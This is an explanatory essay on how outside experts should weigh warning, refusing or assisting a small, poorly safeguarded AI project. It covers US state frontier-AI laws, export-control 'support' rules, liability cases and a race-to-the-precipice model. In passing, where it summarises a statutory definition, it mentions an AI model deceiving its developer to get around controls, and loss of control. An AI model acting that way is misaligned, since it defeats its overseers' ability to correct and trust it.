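# Advising risky AI projects without supplying the means: when outside experts should warn, refuse or assist

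## The request, the three answers, and what "unlicensed" means for AI

Organisations that build artificial intelligence often ask outside experts for help. An outside expert is a person or body with relevant skill, such as an academic, a consultant, a safety charity or a testing firm, who is asked to help but does not run the project and cannot order it to stop. Such requests raise few difficulties when the project is careful, but when its safeguards are weak and it aims to build a very powerful system, the same help may make the system safer, more capable, or both. The expert then has to choose between warning of the danger, declining, and giving some of what the project asks for. Nuclear scientists, doctors and aid workers faced versions of this choice long before AI developers existed, and their experience is useful where AI has too little history of its own.

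### The example project

Every worked example uses the same invented project, a team of 60 engineers with annual revenue below $500 million. The team has rented enough computing power for a training run of 2×10^26 operations. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data, and an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The legal-news site Mondaq, in a summary of the Illinois law described below, reports that only a handful of existing models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The invented run is therefore large today but would be fairly ordinary in a few years.

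The team has no safety staff and no plan for securing the finished model against theft. Its founders state that the run will start in 90 days whatever anyone says. They send an outside expert four requests:

- (a) review our safety tests;
- (b) tell us why our training run fails (smaller trial runs keep breaking down partway);
- (c) help us make the model follow instructions;
- (d) let us name you as our adviser.

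### Warn, refuse, assist

To warn is to tell the project, an authority or the public about the danger. To refuse is to decline to help. To assist is to give some or all of the help the project wants. An expert can combine these answers, for example by writing the invented team a letter that refuses (b) and (d), agrees to (a), and warns that anyone who broke into its servers could copy the model. A refusal also becomes a warning once the expert gives reasons, and those reasons can contain useful information. "Your approach to the trial runs cannot work" is negative guidance, which means telling a group that an approach is wrong without telling it what is right. This may still save the group months.

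The expert should be slowest to hand over the means, which are whatever lets a project build a more capable system: computing power, model weights, code, data, money, staff, and the know-how to make training succeed. The invented team has the engineers and computing power but lacks the know-how, so request (b) is directly for the means, even though answering it might take only a conversation. Request (d) involves no technical knowledge, but a respected name on a website can attract investors and recruits, and the money and staff they bring are also means.

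The counterfactual effect of helping is the difference between what happens with the expert's help and what would have happened without it. If the invented team would have found the fault in its trial runs within six weeks and an expert finds it in one, the expert has saved five weeks of work, not made the whole model possible. Tacit knowledge is skill that passes between people working together and that nobody can fully write down, so an expert may give away more in an afternoon beside the team's engineers than in a published paper. Capability spillover is a gain in a system's power or usefulness that comes as a by-product of safety work. Request (c) is the clearest example, since a model that follows instructions is easier to control and also easier to sell. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, and an expert who agrees only to (d) could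 incur it without seeing any code.

### Three senses of "unlicensed"

An unlicensed project builds powerful AI without official permission. It may lack permission because no licence exists, because it falls below the legal thresholds, or because it evades a licence that the law requires. For AI, the word "unlicensed" usually should not suggest wrongdoing the way it does for a driver or a surgeon.

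The United States has no federal licence for training an AI model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

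The example project could volunteer for this review, but it has no duty to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the gap that opens if major developers decline to take part, and the same gap exists if a small team with no safety staff declines. The government can still intervene without a licensing system. The same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That intervention applied to one existing model and did not create a general duty to ask permission before training another.

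A project can evade a licence only if the law requires one, and American law does require one for some chip sales. Exporters need the Commerce Department's approval to sell advanced AI chips to buyers in China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, and that on 16 November it issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A team that obtained such chips through a front company would be evading a licence in the full sense. The example project rents its computing power, and nothing in its description suggests a breach, though an expert would want to know who it rents from.

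Legal thresholds are where the position of the example project becomes complicated, because it stands above one and below another.

### What the example project owes under present law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All three laws impose one set of duties on any developer of such a model and a heavier set on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that total, so a small team controlled by a rich parent company may legally count as a large developer. The example project has no such parent. We assume that it trains its model in the United States and plans to offer it to users in all three states.

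The founders have no obligations under these laws on the day they write to the expert. California's act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The trial runs are too small to count, so the team becomes a frontier developer when the main run begins, in about March 2027, after the expert has had to answer.

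From then on, all three laws give it some of the same duties. Before or when it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report with a way to contact the team, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the model or about how it manages that risk. This matters if the founders hope request (d) will make a team without safety staff look as if it has a safety programme. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to a state office, and if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

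The details differ between the states. The table draws on the California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois starting date comes from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

| State | In force from | Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | Protection in the act for safety staff who report dangers | State penalty for a developer of this size |
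|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Yes | None |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | None |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes | None |

The last column matters most because, in each act, the civil penalties for failing to publish, failing to report or making a misleading statement apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in the other two states. The example project would have legal duties, but the state could not fine it under these acts for ignoring them.

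The protection for staff is also weaker than it looks, because in California and Illinois it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The invented team employs nobody with that job, so its engineers would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which both acts leave in place.

Several of the duties that an outside expert would most want the law to impose apply only to large developers. These firms must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use third parties to test for those risks, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. In Illinois they must also pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. New York and Illinois require them to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state. This is the nearest thing to a licence in any of the three laws,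 but developers only have to file the statement and pay a fee or assessment, and no official has to approve the model. The example project can start without a framework, audit, filing or security plan and break none of these laws.

If someone then stole the model, the team might not have to report it. Theft of weights is a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most of these are discovered after the damage is done. The reporting duty applies to frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The hypothetical run passes that threshold only halfway through, so it is unclear whether an incident in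 the first half would count, even though the definition of a developer already counts the computing power the team intends to use.

The duty to publish a transparency report also depends on release, which may never happen. A team that keeps its model for internal use does not have to publish one. Giving an outsider access to evaluate the model does not count as release, so the expert could carry out the review in request (a) without triggering that duty.

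New York's law exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer. On that reading, the firm that rents computers to the invented team has no duties under the law either, although it is the only party that could switch them off.

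California's legislators knew they were leaving a gap. They wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. The gap exists because the law uses revenue to judge which companies can bear the cost of compliance. That is a fair reason to spare a small firm paperwork, but a model trained with 2×10^26 operations is no less dangerous when a company of 60 people builds it.

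The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, and the example project would use twenty times that amount. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model above this threshold carries systemic risk, although Mondaq describes it as the threshold for being a "general-purpose AI model" at all. There is no revenue test. If the team placed its model on the European market, it would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These are roughly the tasks that the invented team has no one to do. However, they are conditions on a provider, and the Act does not require anyone to obtain a licence before training.

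### Bills in Congress and proposals to license training

A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the state rules with federal ones. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

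The bill does include licensing, but for inspectors rather than developers. As Fathom (2026) describes it, the government would license competing organisations to verify developers' work and could revoke the licence of any that proved unreliable. Fathom is a non-profit that developed this model and campaigns for it, so its criticism of the bill is more informative than its praise. It says the government needs more tools to make companies close gaps early, and not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

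A small developer might escape most of this. The bill grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft that placed its binding requirements on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these included audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the final law kept that revenue threshold, the example project would face neither. It might even lose duties it would otherwise have, because the same package would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters under the package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

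That part may change. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill to displace only state laws less strict than itself, and was considering going ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the bill's prospects from January, but an expert who must answer within 90 days is safer assuming that the law will stay as it is.

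None of the duties reported for the FRONTIER Act requires developers to get permission to train a model. Rules on whether a model may be trained at all appear only in proposals further from enactment. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The parties would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, prohibit some kinds of AI research, and check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. Because the agreement is meant to halt the advance of the most capable systems, it would forbid a training run as large as the example project's, with no licence to apply for. The main objection is that it depends on two rival governments accepting intrusive inspection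 of an industry that both are trying to lead. No such agreement is in force in December 2026, so the founders' promise to start "whatever anyone says" is only a promise to ignore advice. If one were in force, they would be promising to break the law, and an expert who answered request (b) would be helping them do it.

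## Checks before answering: the project's record and the law on technical advice

The expert needs to know who is making any of the four requests before considering it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe the checks that national guidance usually asks of academics with partners in rival countries. Researchers consider whether someone could misuse the work, look for military links, compare names with sanctions lists, and consult the US list of export-controlled items. These checks may catch a front company or a banned buyer, but they reveal little about whether an honest team is building something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues note that few of the usual tools deal with the details of particular technologies.

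An expert on AI therefore has more to find out: what computing power and staff the project has, who can halt a training run, how well the team protects the model, what has gone wrong before, and whether the team has published a safety plan. Some of this is public for the largest developers.

### What outsiders can verify

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest independent grading of AI developers' safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in the domain that covers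 preparation for systems at least as capable as humans.

These grades partly measure how much a company discloses. The institute relied mainly on public documents, assuming official reports were truthful, and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A good grade is therefore decent evidence that a company publishes its policies and lets outsiders test its models, but weak evidence that its models are safe from theft. Small differences in score mean little, since each reviewer decided how much the indicators within a domain should count.

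The index covers only leading companies, so a team of 60 would not appear in it. But the invented team wants the expert's help, which gives the expert more leverage than the institute has to ask for private records before answering.

### Five facts to establish

Computing power is the easiest claim to check, because the numbers have to agree. Suppose that the invented team rents Nvidia H100 chips, that each performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second in practice, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is:

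2×10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 58,000

The rental contract and the provider's invoices should show roughly this number. If they show 5,000 chips, the run would take more than three years, so either the founders are exaggerating or they have a second supplier they have not mentioned. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $280 million. That is a lot for a company with revenue below $500 million, so the expert should ask who is paying. An investor with a controlling stake might make the team subject to the stricter state rules for large developers, and an investor based in China would raise export law questions.

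The expert can check the project's safety staff by asking for their names and working hours, then speaking to them without the founders present. A typical false answer is an impressive title held by someone who works one day a month. Another is a list of advisers who agreed only to lend their names. Request (d) would add to such a list.

A claim that someone can halt a run needs three pieces of evidence: a document that names the person, proof that their account can stop the job, and a record of them stopping one, either in practice or in a drill. A policy that anyone can raise a concern does not show that anyone can halt a run. Even at large companies, it may be unclear who has this power. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of senior executives, and it urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the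 company's Safety Advisory Group. The invented founders have already said they will start regardless of what anyone says.

Security takes the most access to verify. The expert would want a list of every person and automated account that can copy the weights, logs of who has copied them, and a recent report from specialists the team paid to try to break in. Founders often point to the data centre's security certificate instead, but it covers the provider's buildings and systems. A thief with an engineer's stolen password could still copy the model.

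The best source on past incidents is a dated log that includes near misses. If a team keeps no log, its report of no incidents doesn't show that none occurred. Former employees and previous evaluators can fill in the gaps, but contracts may stop them from talking. The institute found that Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An expert can ask the founders to release former staff from such terms for one conversation, and a refusal would be informative.

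A published safety plan is useful if it sets a measurable limit, names a person who must act when a model reaches it, and specifies the action. The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks of leading companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide, and that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Companies can also change their plans after the expert has helped. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, so the expert should keep a dated copy of the plan and check what earlier versions promised.

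Projects will leave some of the expert's questions unanswered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes new American export rules that deal with this problem. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, a chip exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. An expert could sensibly adopt the same rule. The expert should also ask for records and not make suggestions, because asking "have you tried a lower learning rate?" (the learning rate is how far each training step changes the weights) already starts to answer request (b).

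### American export law on "support"

Under American export law, giving advice can itself be an offence. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, as of 13 August 2026), bars US persons from giving unlicensed "support" to work on nuclear explosives or missiles in certain countries, to work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or to military-intelligence activities in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States.

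The definition of support is broad and includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these activities. The help does not have to be decisive, or even to work. The rule's exclusion for published information applies to the provisions on chip-making, not to these general prohibitions. Advice that makes an activity safer is not exempt. An American who taught a Chinese military-intelligence unit to secure its model against theft would need a licence, and officials would presume against granting it.

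The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, applied this to AI in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued on 13 May. A US person may need a licence to provide any service that may help train AI models for organisations headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies when the person has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter interprets the guidance the same way in *Rescind and Replace* (2025). Helping a Chinese company train a shopping assistant would not normally require a licence under this rule.

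An expert cannot escape the rule by choosing not to find out. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The checks on ownership and funding therefore protect the expert as well as the public.

The support rule, which the 2025 guidance interprets, was still in force in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the rule to cover support for ordinary military users and civilian intelligence services, but the August 2026 text does not include this.

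According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the interim rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. By the usual formula, that is roughly 760 H100 chips, a little over 1% of what the example project would need. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed the export classification for model weights. The support rule applies to a person's services whether or not anything on the control list is transferred, so AI know-how still cannot cross borders freely.

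The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to the models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm doubts the legal basis, because the government had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The department later withdrew the requirement, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so the models returned without a court decision. An expert should ask the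 founders whether they have received such a letter, because a foreign expert who logs in to test the model while one is in force might commit or cause a violation.

### European rules on technical assistance

The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It also covers technical assistance, which it defines to include instruction, training, consulting and passing on working knowledge, even by telephone.

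The European rule is narrower than the American one because it covers only assistance related to items on the EU's control list. A provider needs authorisation if a national authority has told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A provider who discovers such a purpose independently must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. The regulation exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and assistance to a short list of friendly countries, including the United States. A consultant in Paris could therefore answer all four of the invented team's requests without an export authorisation.

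Sanctions can be stricter. Since 2022 the EU has, with limited exceptions, banned IT consultancy for the Russian government and for companies established in Russia, even when the work has no military purpose. An expert who has dual nationality or works in several countries may have to satisfy both American and European rules.

### Liability for what a client does

Export rules concern few clients. More often, an adviser will worry about sharing the blame for harm that an ordinary client causes. The leading American case on this is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The family argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms and did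 too little to stop it.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing. Judges consider knowledge and assistance together, so weaker evidence of one calls for stronger evidence of the other. The companies had offered the same service to billions of people and given the attackers no special treatment. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court used the same reasoning to dismiss Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by their dealers.

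This protects an academic who publishes a textbook on training methods, since she treats all readers alike. It offers less protection to an expert who spends an afternoon with one team's engineers, knows their plans, and tailors the advice to them. The Court took its test from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. She was not present at the murder, but she had kept his books and worked for years in a business she knew was illegal. The expert resembles her in giving close, tailored help, but training a model is legal, so there may be no wrongful act for the expert to join.

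*Taamneh* also has limits as a guide because it interpreted a federal terrorism statute, and state courts, which decide most injury claims, may apply their own rules. Criminal liability is harder to establish because a federal prosecutor must generally show that the helper did something to further a crime and intended it to succeed.

The expert's own carelessness is probably a greater legal risk. Many American courts follow a principle in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, under which someone who undertakes a service they should recognise as necessary to protect other people may owe those people reasonable care. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable after its engineers, who inspected free of charge, carelessly inspected a construction hoist that later fell. No comparable body of decisions exists for AI,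 but request (a) is uncomfortably similar. An expert who skims the invented team's safety tests and calls them adequate could face a claim from someone the model later harms, while an expert who declined the work would face none. The risk is smaller if the expert states in writing what the review covered and what it left out.

### When peaceful help is a crime: *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*

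In a few cases even careful and well-meant help is criminal. US law prohibits knowingly giving "material support", which includes training and expert advice, to a group that the government has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated group that had fought a long armed campaign in Turkey, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The Project asked the courts to rule in advance that the Constitution protected this teaching.

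In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the Humanitarian Law Project. An adviser who knows of a group's designation, or of its terrorism, can commit the offence without wanting violence. Chief Justice John Roberts gave two main reasons why peaceful training could still do harm. It could free resources that the group might then spend on violence, and it could lend the group legitimacy, helping it survive, recruit and raise money. He added that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time while it prepared new attacks.

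Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, replied that the government had not shown how lessons in petitioning the United Nations would free any resources for an attack. He also thought the argument that such help gives a group legitimacy had no clear limit, because independent praise can make a group look respectable too, yet the majority accepted that independent advocacy remained legal. He would have limited the crime to people who knew or intended that their teaching would assist terrorist acts.

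Both reasons can serve as arguments about AI projects, even where the statute does not apply. The first depends on what the project would otherwise have paid for. If a company already employs safety testers, a free review lets it move some of them to making the model more capable. The invented team spends nothing on safety, so a free review of its tests would free up almost nothing, and Breyer has the stronger argument on this point. Roberts's second reason fits request (d) closely, since the founders are asking only for legitimacy.

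The Court also limited its ruling, saying that it did not suggest Congress could apply the same ban to support for domestic organisations. Congress therefore could not assume that *Holder* would allow it to criminalise all advice to a small American AI company.

### How lawyers and engineers draw the line

Two older professions have written rules on dealing with clients who may be breaking the law. Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, forbids a lawyer to counsel or assist conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. It allows the lawyer to discuss the legal consequences of anything the client proposes. The official comment permits an analysis of doubtful conduct but not advice on how to commit a crime and escape punishment. A lawyer could tell the invented team that California's duties start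 above 10^26 operations, but could not show it how to falsify its records so that a larger run appeared to fall below that line.

The engineers' rule depends more on who is doing the work. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' code, members must not aid or abet the unlawful practice of engineering, which mainly means work by people who lack a required licence. They also must not lend their name to a venture they believe is fraudulent or dishonest, and they must put public safety above the client's wishes. Most people who train AI models need no engineering licence, so the rule on unlawful practice rarely applies to them. The rule on names is more useful here, because an engineer bound by this code would have to refuse request (d) if the founders planned to use the engineer's name to imply a safety programme that did not exist.

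The lawyers' distinction, under which an AI expert could always explain but never assist, does not work well for technical advice. A client who understands the law still has to decide whether to obey it, but a team that understands why its training run fails may need nothing more from the expert, so explaining the answer to request (b) would already be assisting.

### The example project as it stands

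On the facts given, the law allows the expert to agree to every request. The hypothetical team needs no licence to train its model, and nothing suggests a weapons project or a military-intelligence customer, so the support rule does not apply and the expert would not be aiding a crime. If the expert learned that the founders meant to design a biological weapon, the law would no longer allow the expert to help, because the part of the support rule on biological weapons applies worldwide and several criminal statutes would also apply.

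The four requests still carry different legal risks. Request (a) exposes the expert to a negligence claim if the review is careless. Request (d) could draw the expert into a dispute with investors who relied on the expert's name. Request (b) seems to carry less legal risk, although it is the most likely to give the team a powerful model that it could not otherwise train. A lawyer would therefore steer a nervous expert away from the safety review and towards fixing the training run, which is nearly the opposite of what would best protect the public. The law can rule out some answers, but here it is a poor guide to choosing among the rest.

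The factual checks are more helpful. The project has already done badly on those covering safety staff, security and who can halt a run. The remaining checks cover the rental contract, the source of the money and the log of failed trial runs. The team could send all of this information within a day if it wished.

### The same project evading a licence

In a variant of the invented case, a company in China secretly owns the team. The team obtained its chips in Malaysia through a front company that hid the ownership from the supplier. The supplier needed an export licence and did not get one. The expert discovers the ownership while checking who is paying.

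From that moment the expert knows of a violation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids anyone to aid, abet or counsel a breach of the export rules, and a wilful offence can bring up to 20 years in prison. The regulations also forbid anyone to service or use an item they know was exported illegally. Fixing the training run on those chips, as in request (b), could fall under either ban. Request (c) carries a similar risk, because teaching the model to follow instructions means more training on the same hardware. For request (a), the risk depends largely on how the expert works. Running tests on the chips uses them, while reading a document about past tests probably does not, though a prosecutor might argue that even this helped the scheme. Agreeing to (d) would help a disguised company look genuine.

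If the owner turned out to work for Chinese military intelligence, these distinctions would no longer apply to an American expert. Any service that might benefit the project, even a safety review, would count as support, and the expert would need a licence that officials would probably refuse. For such clients, Congress and the Commerce Department have in effect made the same choice as the majority in *Holder*, preferring to lose some useful safety advice rather than have to judge which advice is harmless.

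Even then, the expert could tell the founders that they appear to be breaking the law and should hire a lawyer and consider reporting themselves to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency. This advice is different from assisting the offence because it helps the founders stop.

A licence for AI models themselves would have a different effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December, would require official approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Under such a rule, the invented team could train without permission and would break the law only if it released a model without approval. An expert who answered request (b) during training would be helping with a lawful activity, unless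 the founders had already made clear they would release the model without approval. The expert would therefore have to ask about their release plans before agreeing to look at the training run.

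## Estimating whether help would lower or raise the danger

Where the law leaves the choice open, the expert has to work out what the help would change. A project's danger depends on how likely the team is to finish a powerful model and how likely that model is to cause a disaster, so the simplest estimate multiplies the two. Let s0 be the team's chance of success without the expert, and s1 its chance with the expert's help. Let r0 and r1 be the chance of disaster if the team succeeds, again without and with the help. Help lowers the total danger only if:

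s1 × r1 < s0 × r0

Help lowers the danger only if it cuts the risk from a finished model by a larger factor than it raises the chance of finishing one. This calculation leaves out any good the model might do. An expert who objects to joining such a project at all may refuse whatever the result.

### The calculation for the example project

An expert's help can make a model safer and still raise the total danger, if it also makes the project more likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team has a 0.5 chance of success on its own, and that its model would carry a 4% risk of disaster. The total danger is 0.5 × 4% = 2.0%. The expert then reviews the safety tests, finds the fault in the training run and helps make the model follow instructions. The risk falls to 3%, but the chance of success rises to 0.7, so the total danger rises slightly to 0.7 × 3% = 2.1%.

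If the expert leaves out (b), the chance of success might rise only to 0.6, because a more obedient model still attracts some customers and money. The total is then 0.6 × 3% = 1.8%, so the help is worth giving. It would stop being worth giving if the chance of success rose above about 0.67. Giving (b) alone could only add danger, since it raises the chance of success and leaves the risk at 4%.

A rival can reverse this result. Suppose another company has a 0.8 chance of finishing a similar model, with a 2% risk of disaster. That adds 1.6 points, so the combined danger is 3.6% without the expert's help and 3.4% with it. (Adding the figures counts the case of two disasters twice, but the error is under a twentieth of a point.) Now suppose the rival hears of the invented team's progress and shortens its testing, which raises its risk to 2.5%. The combined danger with help becomes 1.8% + 2.0%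 = 3.8%, which is higher than the 3.6% without it. An increase of a quarter of a point in the rival's risk would have been enough to cancel the benefit.

A one-point change in either risk of disaster affects the total far more than a one-point change in the chance of success. With the help in place, one percentage point on the rival's risk moves the total by 0.8 of a point, and one on the invented team's risk moves it by 0.6. One percentage point on the team's chance of success moves it by only 0.03. The risks are also harder to estimate, because the expert can judge the chance of success from the logs of failed trial runs, but nobody has a record of disasters from which to tell a 3% risk from a 4% one.

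The expert can be badly wrong about how dangerous powerful AI is and still reach the right answer, provided the estimate of the proportional improvement is sound. If both of the team's risks were ten times higher, at 40% and 30%, the help would still cut the team's own danger by a tenth. Once the calculation includes a rival's reaction, however, such an error could change the answer unless the estimate of the rival's risk is wrong by the same factor.

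### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simple model of why a rival might cut its precautions. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of precaution, p, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − p. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
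4. The winner's AI works with probability p. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same p, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth p and losing is worth p(1 − e), so the difference is p × e and the expected gain is ε × p × e/μ. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

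p = μ/(e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everyone's. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
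| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger in every column, though extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Knowledge also raises the danger. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses precaution p = Δ/e (or complete precaution if Δ is at least e), where Δ is its lead over the second team. Any more precaution would slow the leader enough to make it worthwhile for the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake.

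This last formula matters to an outside expert because helping a trailing team can make the leader less careful. Suppose the invented team is second, enmity is 0.5, and the expert's help shrinks the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1. The leader's precautions fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. All the added danger comes from the leader, since the team that received the help never wins the race.

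These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Setting μ = 1 means that taking full precautions slows a team by as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible competitors. If μ were 2, two teams ignorant of their capabilities would take full precautions even at maximum enmity. The percentages also depend on there being one prize, on a disaster ruining everyone equally, and on each team choosing its precautions once, with no regulator to stop it.

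*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give away part of the winnings. If the winner gives half to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own victory, the effective enmity halves. For two teams at maximum enmity in the first column, this lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

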